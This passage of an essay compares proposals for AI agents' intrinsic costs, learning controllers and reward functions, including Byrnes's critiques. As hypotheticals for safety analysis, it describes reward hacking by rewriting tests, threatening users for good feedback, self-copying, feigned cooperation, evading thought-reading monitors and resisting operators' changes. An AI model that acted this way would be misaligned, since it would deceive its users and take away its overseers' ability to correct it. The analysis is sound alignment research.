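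Byrnes accepts that this design might lead to an AI that people can control, but only if someone works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. The paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that wants a full battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it, and a curious one has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from new experiences. People have these drives too, but Byrnes argues that they are often kind because most of them also value kindness for its own sake.

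The paper does suggest social drives, such as finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. To illustrate, Byrnes imagines people rating video frames from a robot's camera on a scale of 1 to 10 for whether the robot is interacting with people, whether those people are happy, whether it is in their company, whether they are praising it and whether they are in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain weighted negatively. The designers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

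An AI that strapped people into beds and drugged them until they thanked it could get full marks on the first four questions and the lowest mark for pain. Byrnes objects that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the AI not to do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

The frozen network must score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic must score plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever scores unusually well. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that gives high scores to films of happy people edits its own films and finds that certain strange textures raise the score further.

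The main weakness of an unchangeable cost is that freezing the network, which stops it from getting worse, also stops it from learning that a strange texture is not a happy person. Everitt and colleagues warned that the network could also start to misinterpret its inputs as the agent's perception changes with learning.

Byrnes argues that an AI's motives are a different kind of missing detail, even if LeCun's paper is an early sketch that leaves every other component just as vague. He compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that postpones the question of whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should stop and solve the problem of motives first. Human kindness shows that a solution is possible in principle, but nobody knows in enough detail how kindness works in the brain.

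### A controller shaped by simulated evolution

LeCun is also a co-author of the March 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues, in which engineers no longer write the internal signals. Their architecture has three parts. System A learns by observing, for example by predicting the next frame of a video. System B learns by acting. System M controls when each of them learns or acts and which data each receives.

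System M reads a few measurements, such as prediction error or energy level, and opens or closes connections between the other parts, but it doesn't process images or movements. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the control plane of a computer network, which sets the routes but doesn't carry the traffic. For instance, when a robot meets an unfamiliar toy and its prediction error is high, System M might route the camera images to System A for learning and switch System B to exploration. While the robot charges, it might disconnect the camera and motors and let both systems learn from stored memories.

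The rule that turns measurements into connections stays fixed throughout the agent's life. Dupoux and colleagues admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They answer that a fixed System M could direct attention to a teacher's pointing or gaze, pass on what the teacher shows, and adjust how much the agent learns according to how much it trusts the teacher. What the agent learns from teachers could then change without any change to System M.

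An outer loop shapes System M across many lives. Each agent has parameters φ, which play the role of its genes:

birth: (A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

life: (Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

evolution: choose the φ that minimises 𝓛(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

A and B have an index because they change at every step of a life, while M has none because it doesn't. Env is the environment, and 𝓛 is the fitness function, written as a loss, so lower is better. People design only 𝓛 and the environments by hand.

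𝓛 produces one number at the end of a life, so a life of ten million steps gives Systems A and B ten million chances to learn but gives the outer loop only one data point about how well φ did overall. Luck also affects that number. If identical agents' scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and a new φ improves the average by 1 point, that improvement would equal two standard errors after about 800 lives with each version. If a life takes an hour on one processor, a million lives take 114 years of processor time.

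Meta-gradients get more information out of each lifetime, but Zheng and colleagues had to cut theirs off after five updates, even in small grids. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that two-level methods are very hard to scale to large systems. They suggest starting evolution in simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable. They also think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

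The search would be easier if useful signals were simple, and Dupoux and colleagues support this idea with a table of signals that affect learning in animals. These are some of its entries:

| Signal | Found in | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something moves by itself | Human infants, chicks | They look at it, and infants start to interpret its movement as aimed at a goal |
| An unexpected outcome | Mammals, birds, insects | They pay attention, learn faster and explore more |
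| Uncertainty | Human infants, primates | They stop relying on what they know and may opt out of a choice |
| A reliable companion | Human infants, primates, dogs | They attend to and learn more from it, and explore more when a companion is unreliable |
| Stress | All animals | Low stress favours exploration and mental simulation, while high stress favours quick reactions |

Most signals in the full table need little computation. This is good evidence that a useful signal can be simple, but weaker evidence that an outer loop would find it, because natural selection acted on vastly more lives than any simulation will include. Simple signals are also easier for researchers to discover, so the table may underrepresent complicated ones. A crude signal may work only in the right surroundings. A preference for face-like patterns helps an infant who sees mostly real faces, but it could direct a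 robot's attention to posters.

The most serious objection to a fixed controller is that its rule for switching between modes can become wrong, apart from the danger that evolved signals stop matching the fitness function. Exploring whenever predictions fail is sensible in a simulator where surprises are harmless, but dangerous beside a patient's medical equipment. Systems A and B could learn what the equipment does, but System M would continue to trigger exploration until people intervened or ran the outer loop again.

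### When a fixed learning method stops working

Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents need to learn metacognition, the ability to manage their own learning, which they divide into three parts. An agent must know its abilities, its tasks and the available learning strategies, use this knowledge to plan what to learn and how, and then evaluate whether the plan worked and revise it.

In most current agents, fixed programs written by people largely control how the agent learns. STaR, a method from 2022, has a language model attempt problems with known answers, trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the cycle. The method has no step for checking whether a different way of learning would work better.

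Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed cycles to fail for two reasons. The agent may move to a different kind of task, such as one that requires fine motor skills, where STaR's answer key doesn't help. The agent's abilities may also change, and in particular it may improve faster at solving problems than at checking solutions. Suppose a model solves half its problems and judges its own answers correctly 90% of the time. If it trains only on the answers it approves, 90% of them will be right. On harder problems, where it still solves half but judges only 60% of its answers correctly, 60% of the approved answers will be right.

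Liu and van der Schaar don't want to leave everything to the agent. They worry that an agent in full control could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, whereas people who supervise every step would slow it down. They describe three ways to share the work:

- People and agents jointly oversee learning, each taking the parts they do best.
- People set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them.
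- People start in control and hand over more as the agent proves capable, trustworthy and transparent.

The handover could resemble the path from school to independent research. People would first label good choices of task or strategy, and the agent would later compare the results of its own choices. People could check whether it is ready by measuring how quickly it learns an unfamiliar task, or whether it correctly estimates how hard the task is. They would have to keep changing these tests as the agent improved. Liu and van der Schaar want the agent to learn by trial and error only in closed test environments until people can monitor it continuously and intervene quickly.

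Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that outperformed a version of itself that followed an expert's curriculum. But Voyager chose only its tasks, not its method of acquiring skills, so its success is stronger evidence for letting agents choose what to learn than for letting them choose how to learn. Liu and van der Schaar note that few systems, if any, adapt how they learn, and that testing their claim will require systematic studies.

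An agent may also misjudge its own learning. Language models often misjudge what they can do. If a model overrates its progress, it will keep a bad strategy, and further reflection may only make it more confident. Someone then needs an outside measure to detect the mistake. People supply one when they set the goals and limits, but this fixes the top level of the system, much as in Dupoux and colleagues' proposal. The two proposals differ mainly on whether the method of learning should be able to change during the agent's life.

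### Rewards that users keep correcting

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton go further and let the reward change while people use the agent. A neural network computes the reward from signals measured in the world, and user feedback adjusts the network.

Suppose someone asks for help getting fitter, and the reward is

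r = 1 × change in steps + 0.5 × change in sleep

The agent suggests a walk at midnight, which raises the step score by 2 and lowers the sleep score by 2. With a weight of 1 on steps and 0.5 on sleep, the reward is 2 − 1 = 1. The user complains, and the network raises the weight on sleep to 1.5, so the same suggestion now earns 2 − 3 = −1. The agent can learn from measurements all day, while the user only has to comment occasionally, and nobody has to choose the right weights in advance.

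Byrnes replied, partly in his December 2025 post *Reward Function Design*, that the proposal leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved, meaning that nobody knows what code and training environment would make an advanced AI try to do what its designers want. One problem is reward hacking, as when a program that should pass a set of tests replaces them with code that always reports success. User feedback doesn't prevent this, because an agent could also get good feedback by threatening the user. A reward that depends on feedback is also likely to be riggable.

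Another problem is that feedback arrives only after the agent has acted. That delay is acceptable for a midnight walk, since the user can complain the next day, but not if the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward.

Byrnes also argues that adjusting a reward helps only if at least one of the possible settings is good. In the fitness example, feedback can change the weights on steps and sleep, but no choice of weights makes the agent care whether the user is injured. A larger network could express many more rewards, but they might all still produce an agent that cares more about good feedback than about the user. Byrnes therefore wants better theory about which kinds of reward function to search through before anyone relies on trial and error.

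His objections matter most for agents that can deceive people or escape correction. For an AI fitness coach that can only send messages, a reward that users can correct may well be safer than a fixed one.

### Rewards that read the agent's thoughts

Byrnes proposes that researchers design reward functions deliberately and study human social drives as a model. He distinguishes rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does, or on the state of the world, from rewards that also depend on what it is thinking. He calls the first kind "behaviorist" and says it includes almost every reward in the literature.

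A behaviour-only reward can't distinguish a penalty for stealing from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a theft earns an agent 1 point, and getting caught costs it 10. If it gets caught with probability p, the average reward for stealing is

1 − 10p

The expected reward from stealing is positive whenever p, the chance of getting caught, is below 10%, so training teaches the agent to steal when the risk is low. Byrnes expects that an agent with such a reward will eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm unnoticed. If the reward could detect the intention to steal and subtract 10 every time, stealing would never increase the agent's expected reward, however small the risk of getting caught.

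Curiosity is one of the few familiar rewards that depend on an agent's internal state, since it is based on the prediction errors of the agent's own model. Self-certainty also qualifies, because it depends on a language model's internal probabilities. Models trained on self-certainty often collapsed, so a reward based on internal state is safe only if it measures the right property of that state.

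People get rewards and penalties from their thoughts as well. Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. This doesn't remove the unpleasantness, because believing that a spider is nearby is also unpleasant. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, the person would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. Similarly, people can feel proud when they imagine a friend's approval, and they can feel bad about harming someone even if nobody will ever find out.

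This raises the question of why people don't gradually learn to ignore harm to others who are absent. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has a learned detector for other people that updates only when simple inborn cues, such as a face or a voice, indicate that someone is there. At other times the detector still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't learn, so getting away with harming an absent person can't weaken it. On this account, the signal that guides behaviour is learned, and crude fixed signals like those in Dupoux and colleagues' table control when it can change.

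The same idea could apply to an AI's motives more generally. Training for too long makes the motives fit every flaw in the reward, but stopping too early may leave them dependent on accidents of the agent's first experiences. Byrnes thinks switching off all learning at a set time is too crude and that designers should pause particular updates in particular situations, but he says he has no elegant solution.

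He also suggests that an agent should care about how it reaches its goal. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips scores each plan both on the number of paperclips and on whether people remain in control. If one plan scores 0.9 for paperclips and 0.2 for control, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9, their equally weighted averages are 0.55 and 0.75, so the AI picks the second plan. The control score has to cover the whole plan, because otherwise the AI could take power from people and return it at the end without lowering the score.

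The hardest problem for this approach is that an agent may learn to fool the system that reads its thoughts. If the reader penalises the internal pattern for "steal", training favours representing the same plan in any way the reader doesn't detect. Updating the reader might help it detect these new representations, but could also corrupt it. Freezing it would prevent that but leave it exploitable, as with the frozen network in Byrnes's criticism of LeCun. The human example is only partly encouraging, since human social drives vary in strength and don't stop everyone from harming others.

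A commenter on *Reward Function Design* defends behaviour-only rewards and proposes making the AI averse to risk instead. If w is the AI's gain and α sets its aversion to risk, its utility is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α = 1, a guaranteed payment of 1 is worth 0.63, while a 50% chance of gaining 100 is worth 0.50. The AI would therefore prefer a modest payment for honest work to an even chance of seizing far more. This approach wouldn't require anyone to read the AI's thoughts, but the AI would have to trust people to pay it, and its risk aversion would have to persist at much larger stakes than in training.

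### Who sets the criterion and who can change it

The proposals leave different parts open to change.

| Proposal | Who sets the criterion | What may change during use | What people could audit or switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | Designers, who write the intrinsic cost | The critic and the world model, and possibly the weights on the drives | The hard-coded terms, though any trained terms would be harder to check |
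| Dupoux and colleagues | Designers, who write the fitness function and environments | Systems A and B | System M's measurements and the connections it opens |
| Liu and van der Schaar | People, who set goals and limits when the work is shared | The agent's tasks, strategies and evaluation of its own learning | Its learning decisions, and its freedom to explore outside test environments |
| Silver and Sutton | Users, through their feedback | The reward network and the agent | The measured signals and the record of feedback |
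| *Reward Function Design* | Designers, who write the social drives | The agent's motives, with some updates paused | The component that reads thoughts, and the weight on each drive |

People ultimately control the criterion in every row, at least in principle. Users can give new feedback at any time in Silver and Sutton's design, but a mistake in Dupoux and colleagues' fitness function affects an agent's whole life before anyone can rerun the outer loop.

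System M looks like the easiest component to audit. Dupoux and colleagues call for ways to inspect it and intervene in it, and it has far fewer inputs and outputs than the networks it controls. An engineer could see from a log that high prediction error made the robot explore, and could block that connection near medical equipment. But the engineer couldn't tell from the log which goals System B had already learned. Liu and van der Schaar's agents would be harder to audit because their learning methods could change between inspections.

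LeCun's paper proposes an intrinsic cost that neither learning nor outside intervention can change. This protects it from attackers, but it also keeps its designers from fixing mistakes. Designers could instead block the agent from changing the cost and keep their own access.

Suppose an agent estimates a plan's value separately for each drive, and one plan scores 0.8 for curiosity and −0.5 for following rules. With equal weights of 1, the total is 0.3, so the agent favors the plan. If an engineer raises the weight on rules to 3, the total becomes −0.7, and the agent drops the plan without any retraining. An agent that can foresee the change might try to prevent it, so the engineer's access is useful only if the agent can't block it or has no incentive to.
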